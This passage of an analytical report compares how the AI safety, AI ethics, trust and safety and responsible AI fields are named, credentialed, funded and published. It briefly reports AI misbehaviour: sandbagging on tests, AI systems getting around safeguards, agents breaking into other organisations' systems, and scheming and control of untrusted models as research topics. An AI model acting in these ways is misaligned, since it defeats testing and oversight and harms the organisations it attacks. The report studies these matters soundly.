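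This is a good argument for clear goals, but ease of testing doesn't explain why the institute dropped bias research and kept alignment research. The gap between 93% and 13% in the career-advice experiment on bias is as clear a result as any cyber test produces. Some of the alignment research is very hard to test. The institute concedes in its agenda that there are no known reliable ways to stop a sufficiently capable AI system from getting around safeguards, and it warns of "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

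A better argument for specialising, made in the founding paper, is that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Any competent university can measure bias in career advice, but it can't check a model's answers against classified research on weapons. An institute with limited staff should probably do what nobody else can. But the institute could still have run other people's bias tests while it had early access to a model, which would have taken much less effort than designing its own.

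### The British institute in late 2026

Despite its new name, the institute is not concerned only with human attackers. Its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Burnham read out the first warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Alignment researchers could have given the same warnings in 2023, when a prime minister would have been less likely to repeat them.

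The government has also brought the institute into emergency planning. After several cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, ministers asked it to help develop ways to contain such incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The National Cyber Security Centre is working on this too.

The institute has no legal power, despite its name and the prime minister's attention. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. This weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17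 days.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more than test unreleased models, for instance by helping British firms become trusted providers of AI assurance. They think this would exceed its remit as a "security research body" and require a political decision to widen it. The founding paper had listed assurance methods among the tools the institute might build, but their proposal goes further by including support for a whole industry. The narrower description of the institute seems to have made some work harder to justify, even though no law prohibits it.

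### The American institute's three names

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The latest name leaves out "safety" but includes "super intelligence", the kind of AI that alignment researchers have worried about most.

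It is hard to tell how far the tasks changed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still describes the US centre as responsible for assessing the safety of new AI products. It also calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders could compare the British institute's work before and after its renaming because it published its plans and some of its results. For the US centre, they have to rely on leaks and official announcements.

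The centre's reporting line probably matters more than its name. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. If a tester finds that a new American model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack while the president is promoting its maker, the tester may find it harder to insist on the result when answering to the White House. But a small agency with no permanent leader might struggle to get companies' attention without the president's backing.

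In September, the White House asked for American reviews of new models to come before British ones. This suggests that it still considered testing important and wanted to know what the models could do before anyone else did, even though it had dropped the word "safety".

### One task under several names

Names also vary between organisations that do the same work. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon was a job for the AI responsibility team at Google DeepMind and the Preparedness team at OpenAI. The British government calls this work security. Someone who compared only the names would wrongly conclude that the organisations were worried about different things.

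Anthropic now calls its trust and safety team Safeguards, a name that suggests engineering more than content moderation. The British institute also has a safeguards team and uses the word for technical measures against misuse. It has tested early versions of Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", a system for blocking harmful requests. A name like this could help a team hire machine-learning engineers or avoid the political attacks on moderation. It may also be accurate, if software now does much of what moderators used to do.

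Job adverts, which Shulruff used to study trust and safety, would help show whether renaming a team changed its tasks or only its status. If the team still recruits people to write policies and respond to incidents, but with higher salaries and more influence over the product, its status has changed more than its work. If it recruits mostly people who train classifiers, a different occupation has taken over the job. Adverts would be more informative than an announcement of the new name, because companies choose titles partly for how they sound.

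Britain's use of "security" adds another name to the series that began with algorithmic fairness. The older fields continued as the newer names became popular. *Mind the Gap* counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. But people who study fairness can no longer assume that a government's main AI institute will treat their subject as part of its job.

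*Building and Governing AI Systems* notes that communities with unsettled names offer newcomers routes that are more open but less defined. The paper comes from a school of social work and argues that social workers should hold decision-making jobs in technology, so these routes have practical importance for its argument. A settled profession would probably require a qualification from such newcomers. But this openness puts people already in the field at a disadvantage when the preferred name changes. Someone who spent five years as a "responsible AI lead" may have to persuade an employer looking for "AI safety" experience that much of the work was the same.

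## Certificates, associations and fellowships: how each group decides who belongs

Responsible AI now has many certificates, trust and safety has a professional association with a curriculum, and alignment researchers mostly judge newcomers by fellowships and published work. A certificate could help a "responsible AI lead" whose job title has gone out of fashion, because it shows employers what the holder knows. If employers had to hire certificate holders, it would also give the occupation closure, meaning control over who can enter it.

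### A privacy association's exam

The leading certificate in responsible AI is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), offered by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). "AI governance" here covers much of the work that responsible AI staff do. The IAPP launched the exam in March 2024 (IAPP, 2024).

Candidates for IAPP's AIGP certificate answer 100 questions in two and three-quarter hours, at home or at a test centre. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* lists the price as $799, or $649 for members. The exam has no prerequisites, according to Training Camp's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained*. The certificate lasts two years, and holders renew it by earning 20 credits of further education and paying a fee, which membership covers. IAPP's training course takes 13 hours, so someone could complete the course and the exam in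 about two working days.

White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that the IAPP has issued more than 100,000 certificates of all kinds. The number of people who hold them is smaller, because one person can hold several. Tobey already had four others. The AIGP probably accounts for a small part of the total, because it is much newer than the association's privacy certificates.

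Employers seem to value the AIGP, but the evidence comes mostly from people with an interest in it. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, an executive at the technology company HCLTech, who holds the certificate herself, says it "stands out when recruiting new staff". But only 13% of the more than 670 respondents to the report's survey, from 45 countries, named a lack of professional training or certification as an obstacle to AI governance, while 49% named a poor understanding of AI. The survey took place in spring 2024, when the exam was new, so employers may care more about certificates now.

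### What follows when privacy staff take on AI

The AIGP also strengthens the claim of a fourth occupation, privacy, to the work. IAPP reports that in the same survey, 57% of respondents said their privacy function had or would get extra responsibility for AI governance, while only 35% said this of their ethics function. A privacy association's survey probably reaches a lot of privacy staff, which could inflate the first figure. The association also wants this expansion. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) argue in *Privacy Governance Report 2024* that the privacy profession is well placed to take on broader duties, including AI governance.

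Privacy staff bring their own methods. Organisations commonly assess AI risks by adding questions about AI to their existing privacy forms, according to the IAPP. For the chatbot that told a user with epilepsy to stop taking their tablets, a privacy form would cover what health information the chatbot collects, why the company needs it and how long the company keeps it. The company could answer all of these questions well while the chatbot kept giving dangerous advice. The AIGP exam does cover responsible development as well as data protection, and an assessor with that wider training might add a question about medical advice, but they would have to think of it themselves.

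The arrangement also has an advantage. European data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer who reports to top management, and it forbids them to dismiss the officer for doing the job. Responsible AI staff have never had such protection. If AI reviews become part of privacy reviews, those staff could gain some of the officer's authority, at least where a product uses personal data.

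Privacy teams may not have time for the extra work, however. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for a 2026 report and found that the median team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Kanthasamy and colleagues had earlier found that over 80% of privacy professionals had duties beyond their main job. A shrinking team with more tasks will tend to prefer a form it can complete quickly. A privacy officer with an AIGP is still a clear improvement for a small company that would otherwise have nobody reviewing its AI, but would be a poor substitute for people who can test models at a company that builds its own.

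### Unclear jobs and too many courses

techUK, a British trade association with about 1,000 members, examined the whole occupation in *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025) and identified three gaps. Companies disagree about where to place responsible AI staff and how much authority to give them. There is no structured career path, and employers have little guidance on which qualifications show real expertise. The short courses the paper lists take 6 to 30 hours, and the master's degrees take 10 to 22 months.

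techUK compares the field to privacy work 20 years ago, when people also came to it from many directions. It expects more standard routes to develop but worries about what they will do to the job. Ethics work could drift into "pure compliance functions", much as critics say has happened to moderation, and certificates might speed this up. A course can teach someone the steps for approving a system more easily than it can teach them to notice that the steps miss something.

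There is also no obvious body to issue a standard certificate. techUK warns that a commercial body might put profit first, a university might charge too much, and an industry association might understand employers' needs but not society's. The last objection also applies to techUK, an industry association that asks policymakers to support collaboration "through networks like techUK". Its main proposal is for professional bodies to accept several routes into the field and to separate ethics, audit and compliance. The separation makes sense because someone who helped to design a safeguard is badly placed to audit it, but small companies will struggle to afford three people.

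One exam is unlikely to fit everyone in responsible AI because the field includes several occupations. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022, interviewed 14 people who held such jobs, and identified seven occupations: technical researcher, policy or social researcher, engineer, data scientist, manager, director and policy analyst. The data scientist tests models for fairness and needs to program, while the policy analyst interprets laws and talks to policymakers. A 100-question exam could cover some of what both should know, but a data scientist could pass it without having measured a model's fairness. This matters because Deng and colleagues found practitioners running fairness measures they didn't understand.

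Four of those seven occupations do research or build tools. By 2025 techUK was describing someone whose main value often lies in bringing other experts together. The job may have shifted from research and tool-building toward coordinating people, although the two studies used different methods and techUK looked only at Britain. If so, a general exam suits the job better than it would have in 2021, and the occupation has less technical knowledge of its own.

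Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The company pays an outside auditor to check that it has an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. The standard requires competent staff but lets the company decide what education, training or experience makes them competent. A company could therefore be certified without employing anyone who has an AIGP or a degree in AI ethics.

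### The trust and safety curriculum

The Trust & Safety Professional Association has focused on describing the work. Its free online curriculum explains the field's history, roles and vocabulary, and the association also sorts abusive content into categories. This list of categories can be more influential than an exam, because companies can copy it when they write their first rules. It also defines what counts as abuse for newcomers, which Abbott calls "diagnosis" in his account of professional work.

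In *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards*, Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared these categories with the published rules of 12 livestreaming platforms. The categories matched the rules well overall, and best for Twitch and YouTube. They matched only partly for adult camming sites, where people perform sexually for a live audience, and for AfreecaTV, a Korean service. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that the field has a limited picture of its own industry.

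The standard categories may match Twitch and YouTube well because the platforms followed the association, or because people who had worked at large American companies wrote down what those companies already did. Either way, the categories are less helpful to a moderator at a camming site, who deals with abuse all day. Nobody has barred that moderator from the profession, but a curriculum can exclude people because its writers had other workplaces in mind.

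Evans (2025) found that, by early 2025, the association and similar bodies had not set professional standards or defined the qualifications for each role. Evans, a former lawyer who has also worked at TikTok and as a film regulator, wrote the report, *Advancing Trust & Safety*, for the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. Training courses existed, mostly in the United States, but were neither compulsory nor standardised. There was no agreement even on how long a new moderator should work under supervision before removing content alone.

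Evans proposes a code of practice that would put a professional's duty to users and society, especially children, above the employer's commercial interests. Companies would let trust and safety staff delay or withdraw a product whose risks remained too high. They would keep written records of safety advice that executives rejected, and would warn regulators before making staff cuts that might affect safety. They would also stop tying trust and safety staff's pay to growth. An employee who owns shares in a video app, for example, has a financial reason to want to keep a feature that keeps teenagers awake.

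A code could help the people it restricts. An accountant can refuse to sign misleading accounts by pointing to rules that bind every accountant, so the client can't simply hire another one who will sign. A trust and safety manager who cited a voluntary code would be in a weaker position, because the company could replace the manager with someone who had never signed it. Evans recognises this and wants laws to support the code, with penalties that could include losing the right to practise. No such right exists in trust and safety at present, so legislators would first have to create it.

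### How alignment researchers get in

Alignment also has short courses, such as BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals, which takes 15 hours online and which techUK lists beside the responsible AI certificates. But a course is mostly a way to learn the subject and meet people. Reputation matters more, and newcomers can build it by writing on sites such as LessWrong, where readers vote on posts and the votes of well-regarded members count for more.

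The closest thing to a formal entrance to alignment work is a research fellowship. MATS, a large and well-known one, has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's results. The mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. According to MATS's information for applicants, fellows in summer 2026 spent 12 weeks on research and received $15,000, housing, and $12,000 for computing. MATS announced that the autumn programme lasted ten weeks and began a move to three cohorts a year.

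Until 2026, each MATS research stream chose its own fellows. *Where do MATS alumni go?* notes that the summer 2026 cohort was the first to go through a central review. The old method resembled an apprenticeship, with mentors picking the people they would work with, while a central review is closer to university admissions. It may be fairer to applicants whom no mentor has heard of, depending on what the reviewers look for.

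MATS reports that it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and that they have written more than 160 papers together. It says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have founded start-ups in the field. These figures don't show how much the fellowship contributed, because MATS picks people who already want this career and seem good at it, and many of them might have found such jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. A 2025 survey asking alumni what the programme had done for them drew 123 replies, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

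A fellowship also doesn't commit anyone to safety work. In a 2024 report by MATS, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Whether those two had left the field depends on how one sees Anthropic, and the field has no professional body to decide.

Ten or twelve weeks of supervised research tests ability much better than a 100-question exam, because the mentor sees whether the fellow can choose a good problem, notice a mistake and finish a project. But the mentors often work for the companies that hire alignment researchers, so employees of those companies help decide who gets a reputation for being good at checking the companies. The fellowships probably select for technical skill very well, but it is less clear that they select for willingness to tell an employer that its safety research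 is wrong.

### A code for papers instead of people

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes standards for the research but does not address who may do it. It starts from a difference between ordinary AI research and safety research. Someone who builds a better translation system has to show that it usually works, while someone who claims a model won't help with a bioweapon has to show that it won't even when people try hard to make it. A good average score is little evidence of that.

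The proposed code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses before an experiment, publish failures as well as successes, and keep a running record of what they don't know. For any major safety result, they would commission at least one independent team to look for flaws in it. If a company reported that a new training method stops its model from lying, for example, outsiders would look for situations in which the model still lies before anyone relied on the result. Researchers could withhold dangerous information and trade secrets, but they would have to list what they withheld and why.

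Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main result. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and all four were about red teaming or robustness, where such tests are the subject of the research. The study gives a rough idea at best, because Navaie did all the coding and, with only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

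If only one laboratory adopted the code, it would publish later than its rivals while it waited for a hostile replication, and its papers would look less impressive because they included the failures. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem. If conferences and funders required the code, it could become a form of closure, since work that ignored it would stop counting as safety research. The requirement would put pressure on large companies, whose models outsiders can't easily test. It could also exclude graduate students with good ideas but no money to pay a second team, unless funders covered the cost.

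### Does any of this amount to closure?

| Route | What it requires | Cost | Numbers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP certificate | An exam, with no prerequisites | $649 to $799, plus renewal | Included in over 100,000 IAPP certificates of all kinds | IAPP |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An audit of how a company manages AI | The company pays the auditor | Certifies organisations, not people | An outside auditor |
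| Trust and safety association | Membership, with no licence to practise | The curriculum is free | Over 2,000 members, roughly one worker in fifty | Employers hire whom they like |
| MATS fellowship | 10 to 12 weeks of supervised research | None, and fellows receive about $5,000 a month | About 120 fellows per cohort | A central review, formerly each research stream |

None of these routes gives an occupation the legal power to keep outsiders from doing its work. A company can put someone with no certificate, membership or fellowship in charge of any of it.

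Alignment probably does the most to keep outsiders out informally, even though it relies least on certificates. Almost anyone with $799 and a few free evenings can attempt the AIGP exam. A fellowship with 120 places is much harder to get, and rejected applicants miss the mentor's recommendation as well as the training. If laboratories mostly hire people their staff already know, that may be harder for an outsider to overcome than an exam. But these barriers restrict who joins the occupation more than who does the work. When Anthropic wanted more people on alignment in November 2026, it moved them from other technical teams.

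Certificates in responsible AI could still become a barrier to entry even if no law requires them. If enough employers ask for the AIGP in job adverts, applicants will feel they have to get it, and then more employers will ask for it. techUK worries that this would hurt people with less money, and experienced staff who would have to pay to prove what they already know. Rival certificates reduce the risk for now, because no single body controls entry.

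### What the law asks of staff

The law mostly requires companies to employ competent people without specifying how those people should prove their competence. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires "appropriately qualified staff". In Britain, Ofcom's draft code on illegal content required platforms to write down what senior staff are responsible for, as Evans notes. This makes it easier to hold the right executive responsible but doesn't set a qualification.

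As passed in 2024, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "AI literacy", meaning that staff understand AI well enough for their work. It did not specify a course or exam. In its draft of the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in July 2026, the European Commission proposed that governments should encourage such training and that the Act should no longer require it of companies. Under either approach, an employer could meet the standard with an afternoon of in-house training for some staff. The duty has benefited course providers, but it does not restrict any work to people who have completed a course.

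The Act's rules on high-risk systems go a little further. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants, for instance, will have to assign human oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Responsible AI staff have usually lacked authority, but the company could give the role to a recruitment manager instead. The Omnibus also postponed these rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

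### Licensing the engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed in 2025 that the United States go much further and license AI engineers as it licenses doctors. Nobody could build commercial AI products without a licence. A federal board would set the training requirements and decide which tasks need a licence. Engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards, and those who failed to meet them could face malpractice suits or lose their licence. Academic research and open-source projects would be exempt.

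Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for hospitals. One review found that none of the 62 models it examined was fit for clinical use, often because of basic mistakes with data. A licensed engineer might have refused to release such a tool, because releasing it could end their career. Sharma compares this engineer to a doctor whose hospital wants them to see twice as many patients. The doctor can refuse if the care would become negligent, and the hospital can't get around this by hiring someone without a licence. Ali and colleagues' interviewees feared for their jobs if they objected to a launch, and they had no such argument to make.

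A licence would also make clear who is responsible. After a hotel walkway in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, the lead engineer argued that colleagues were responsible for their own parts of the design. The professional body decided that the engineer whose seal approved the design was responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the last safety test.

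Critics of licensing object that people already in an occupation often make entry harder than it needs to be, which keeps competitors out and prices up. American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, a difference that is hard to justify on safety grounds. Doctors have used their control of licensing boards to keep other health workers from doing tasks they could do safely, and those boards have often been slow to discipline doctors.

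Sharma accepts much of this but argues for better boards. Even severe critics of licensing concede that it can be worthwhile when customers can't judge quality, as with AI. She suggests appointing members of the public to the board, including as many non-practising engineers as practising ones, funding it properly, and letting a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards. Competition law could deal with rules that exist only to keep people out.

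This is a good reply to the charge of protectionism, but a licence also needs agreed standards. Another law professor, Bryan Choi, doubts that AI engineering has enough consensus to support a professional standard of care. Sharma answers that licensing would force the field to develop one, and that medicine uses drugs without always knowing why they work. This answer is convincing for mistakes like those in the COVID tools, which competent engineers already knew how to avoid. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because nobody yet has a method that a board could require.

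The licence would go to the people who build AI, so it could considerably change the relations between the three occupations. Alignment researchers who train commercial models would probably need one and would gain the accompanying right to refuse. A trust and safety analyst or a fairness reviewer might not qualify, and would then depend on a licensed engineer to act on their findings. Sharma lets the board decide whether testing a model or assembling its training data counts as engineering, a decision that would affect much of the work responsible AI staff do.

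## Papers, money and risk thresholds: how the line between safety and ethics directs resources

Conference reviewers, donors and AI companies have to choose which harms deserve their attention, and many see this as a choice between AI safety and AI ethics, even though no licence separates the two fields. Published papers, grants and company policies give some idea of how much the division matters.

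### What AI conferences publish

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied 69,290 papers that ten major AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or something else. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, by which time safety had overtaken ethics. The sharp rise began in 2024, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT, when safety's share went from 1.5% to 4.0%.

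Ethics research grew during the same period. The conferences nearly tripled in size, while the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 318 (4.6%) |
| Accepted in 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated scores as evidence | 93.8% | 68.5% |
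| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Abstract mentions race, 2020 to 2025 | 8 of 2,182 | 442 of 4,226 |

Silva and Oduro focus mainly on race. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, six of them only because it is a column in a dataset, and none names Black communities. They warn that this result is partly due to their own definitions. They define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, because AI companies' risk policies do. A paper on social bias in a language model is therefore classed as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. Under the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, which includes any research meant to reduce harm from AI, most of the papers on racial harm would be safety research.

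To get around this problem, Silva and Oduro offer three measures that they say don't depend on how they labelled each paper. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on the labels, because a study of racial bias in a chatbot would usually have been labelled ethics already. The other two, vocabulary and conferences, provide better evidence. Of the 254 papers they found that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which publish just 2.5% of all the papers.

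Several of those papers found that safety tools (filters for toxic language and, in one case, alignment training) harm speakers of African American English. Someone who builds such filters would want to know this but may never see the research, because it is framed as ethics. Ethics researchers rarely write about Black communities either. Silva and Oduro found 77 papers that name these communities, or 1.8% of ethics research.

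The typical safety paper at these conferences is a computer experiment on a language model. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about catastrophic risk, which here covers scheming, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to control a model that can't be trusted. That count understates the interest in catastrophic risk, because many interpretability researchers hope to catch a deceptive model, and companies often publish their tests for dangerous capabilities in reports that no conference reviews.

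Computational experiments are cheap, which may explain part of their growth. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety, ethics and related fields and interviewed 17. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned an estimated $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, but had to give it up after losing a grant. A field that rarely studies people can grow much faster on the same money, whether or not the risks it studies are more serious.

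### How separate are the researchers?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examine who writes papers with whom, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences. They report that 83.1% of ties between co-authors stay within one community, and call the structure "deeply insular". But one of their tables shows that 51% of authors with at least two papers have a mixed record, meaning their work matched keywords from both fields.

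Roytburg and Miller do not say how they count the ties of these mixed authors, but most of the answer can be worked out from their other results. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stay within ethics. If every tie is within safety, within ethics or between the two, these figures imply that exactly 83.1% of all ties stay within one field. Out of 100 ties, about 47 would join two safety researchers, 36 would join two ethics researchers and 17 would join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, which leaves none for a separate group of mixed authors.

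Roytburg and Miller must have assigned researchers with mixed records to one side, presumably the side that most of their work fits. Someone with four papers on safety and one on fairness would count as a safety researcher. If they had left these researchers out, they would have found no co-authorship ties between the two sides, because a joint paper goes on both people's records, so one record can't be purely safety while the other is purely ethics.

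The 83.1% therefore shows that people mostly collaborate with others who lean the same way. It does not support Roytburg and Miller's claim that these collaborators focus exclusively on safety or ethics. The 51% has a different weakness. The list of safety keywords includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher who used either word in an abstract could end up with a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so a few prolific people seem to connect most of this research, whatever its subject.

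They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was thus slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, which makes the divide look even smaller. The two fields are still separated, since assigning the labels at random would have connected 21.5% of the cross-field pairs, but the separation is far from complete.

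Which papers count as safety research also depends heavily on who classifies them. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers in both studies. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27% of those they called safety. Silva and Oduro thought most of the other papers in the safety group were about reliability or general machine learning. Anyone who says that safety research is booming, or that it ignores some problem, should therefore say which definition they are using.

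Researchers' own descriptions also suggest a lot of overlap. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of 93 people said they worked in more than one area of research (technical, social, governance or philosophical). Technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines the least. The survey recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so its respondents are probably more open to combining the two than most researchers.

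### Who pays for the research

A few donors provide much of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" over about two years from January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

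How donors define the problem affects who can apply for funding. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offers grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A lawyer who wants to study discrimination by hiring software would need another funder.

Ten foundations have committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about the same as Coefficient Giving's recent spending on AI, but much of it will not fund AI ethics research because Humanity AI also covers the arts, work, democracy, education and security. Its first grants came to just over $18 million. Nine organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and DAIR, the research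 institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*. By comparison, a single AI safety nonprofit announced more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Adding up the totals for each field would count some dollars twice, because Coefficient Giving is one of FAR.AI's main supporters. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are also private, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for applicants, describes their total as unknown. Some donors also fund both fields. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, but its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totalling $450,000, for international meetings of scientists on AI safety. It paid for the 2026 meetings from a programme on just societies, democracy and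 rights. Packard also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million from four AI companies and several donors, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Philanthropy provides only part of the money. The British government pays for the AI Security Institute, and Canada and Germany have promised LawZero about as much as Coefficient Giving spent on AI in two years. Companies probably spend more than any of these funders on their own alignment researchers and responsible AI staff, but they rarely publish the figures.

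Staff numbers are even harder to compare. Organisations working on AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 were technical. This estimate assumes only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, which seems low. It also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which many would call an AI ethics organisation and which received one of Humanity AI's first grants. Microsoft alone had more than 400 full-time and part-time responsible AI staff at the end of 2023, and a total for the whole occupation would also have to include other companies, university departments and campaign groups. Safety looks bigger among specialised nonprofits, but counting everyone whose job includes some of the work might well make ethics look bigger.

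### How a small community shapes a field

Money may matter more for how closely it connects people than for how much it buys. Silva and Oduro draw on Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of deciding what is true. Its members worry about long-term and catastrophic risks, use similar methods and often have the same funders. They meet through web forums and career advice, and they publish forecasts and run prize competitions as well as writing papers. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits this culture with driving much of today's AI research and policymaking.

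Transformer shows that the same circle of donors supports the programmes that train alignment researchers and many of the nonprofits that hire them. METR has recruited people both from AI companies and from organisations linked to those donors. These connections speed up cooperation, because people can message someone they already know instead of checking a stranger's qualifications, but they also make it easier for fashionable ideas to escape criticism. Researchers in language technology complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent methods that others published years ago. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in the area, explained its popularity by writing, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

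Donors didn't fund most of the growth in papers, however. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences had a visible connection to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only about 150 of the more than 950 safety papers at two of those conferences had one. Some connections are easy to miss, but most of the new authors seem to come from outside the original community. They may have chosen safety because language models are interesting and the experiments are cheap, and many may not share the community's views about extinction.

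### Risk thresholds

Frontier safety frameworks turn a definition of safety into a rule about what a company must do. In them, a developer names certain dangerous capabilities, says how it will test for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model passes a threshold. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until such requests can be blocked.

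The frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Silva and Oduro point out that most have no trigger for discrimination, but they give two exceptions. Under NVIDIA's framework, "unlawful discrimination at scale" leads to a compulsory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

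Suppose a company tests a new model before launch and finds that it gives better advice on growing a dangerous virus than the framework allows, and that it ranks job applicants with typically Black names below others with the same qualifications. The virus result triggers a procedure that the company has publicly committed to follow, so ignoring it would be embarrassing and could have legal consequences. The company has made no such commitment about the result on job applicants, so responsible AI staff have to persuade a product manager to act on it, even though it may be just as reliable.

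There are reasons to treat discrimination differently from catastrophic risks. A threshold is most useful for harm that is sudden and irreversible, because there may be no chance to fix the model afterwards. No single number separates a fair model from an unfair one, and discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, so a test before release can miss it or find a problem that never arises. Many countries also have discrimination laws already, whereas few laws deal with an AI system that escapes human control.

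These are good reasons to use a different kind of trigger, but not to have none. NVIDIA's rule doesn't need a perfect number because it sends the case to a committee, which can consider how customers will use the product. Companies have also written thresholds for loss of control, even though those are hard to define too. But if NVIDIA's committee never delays anything, its rule may achieve as little as some of the ethics procedures at other companies.

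### The distraction argument

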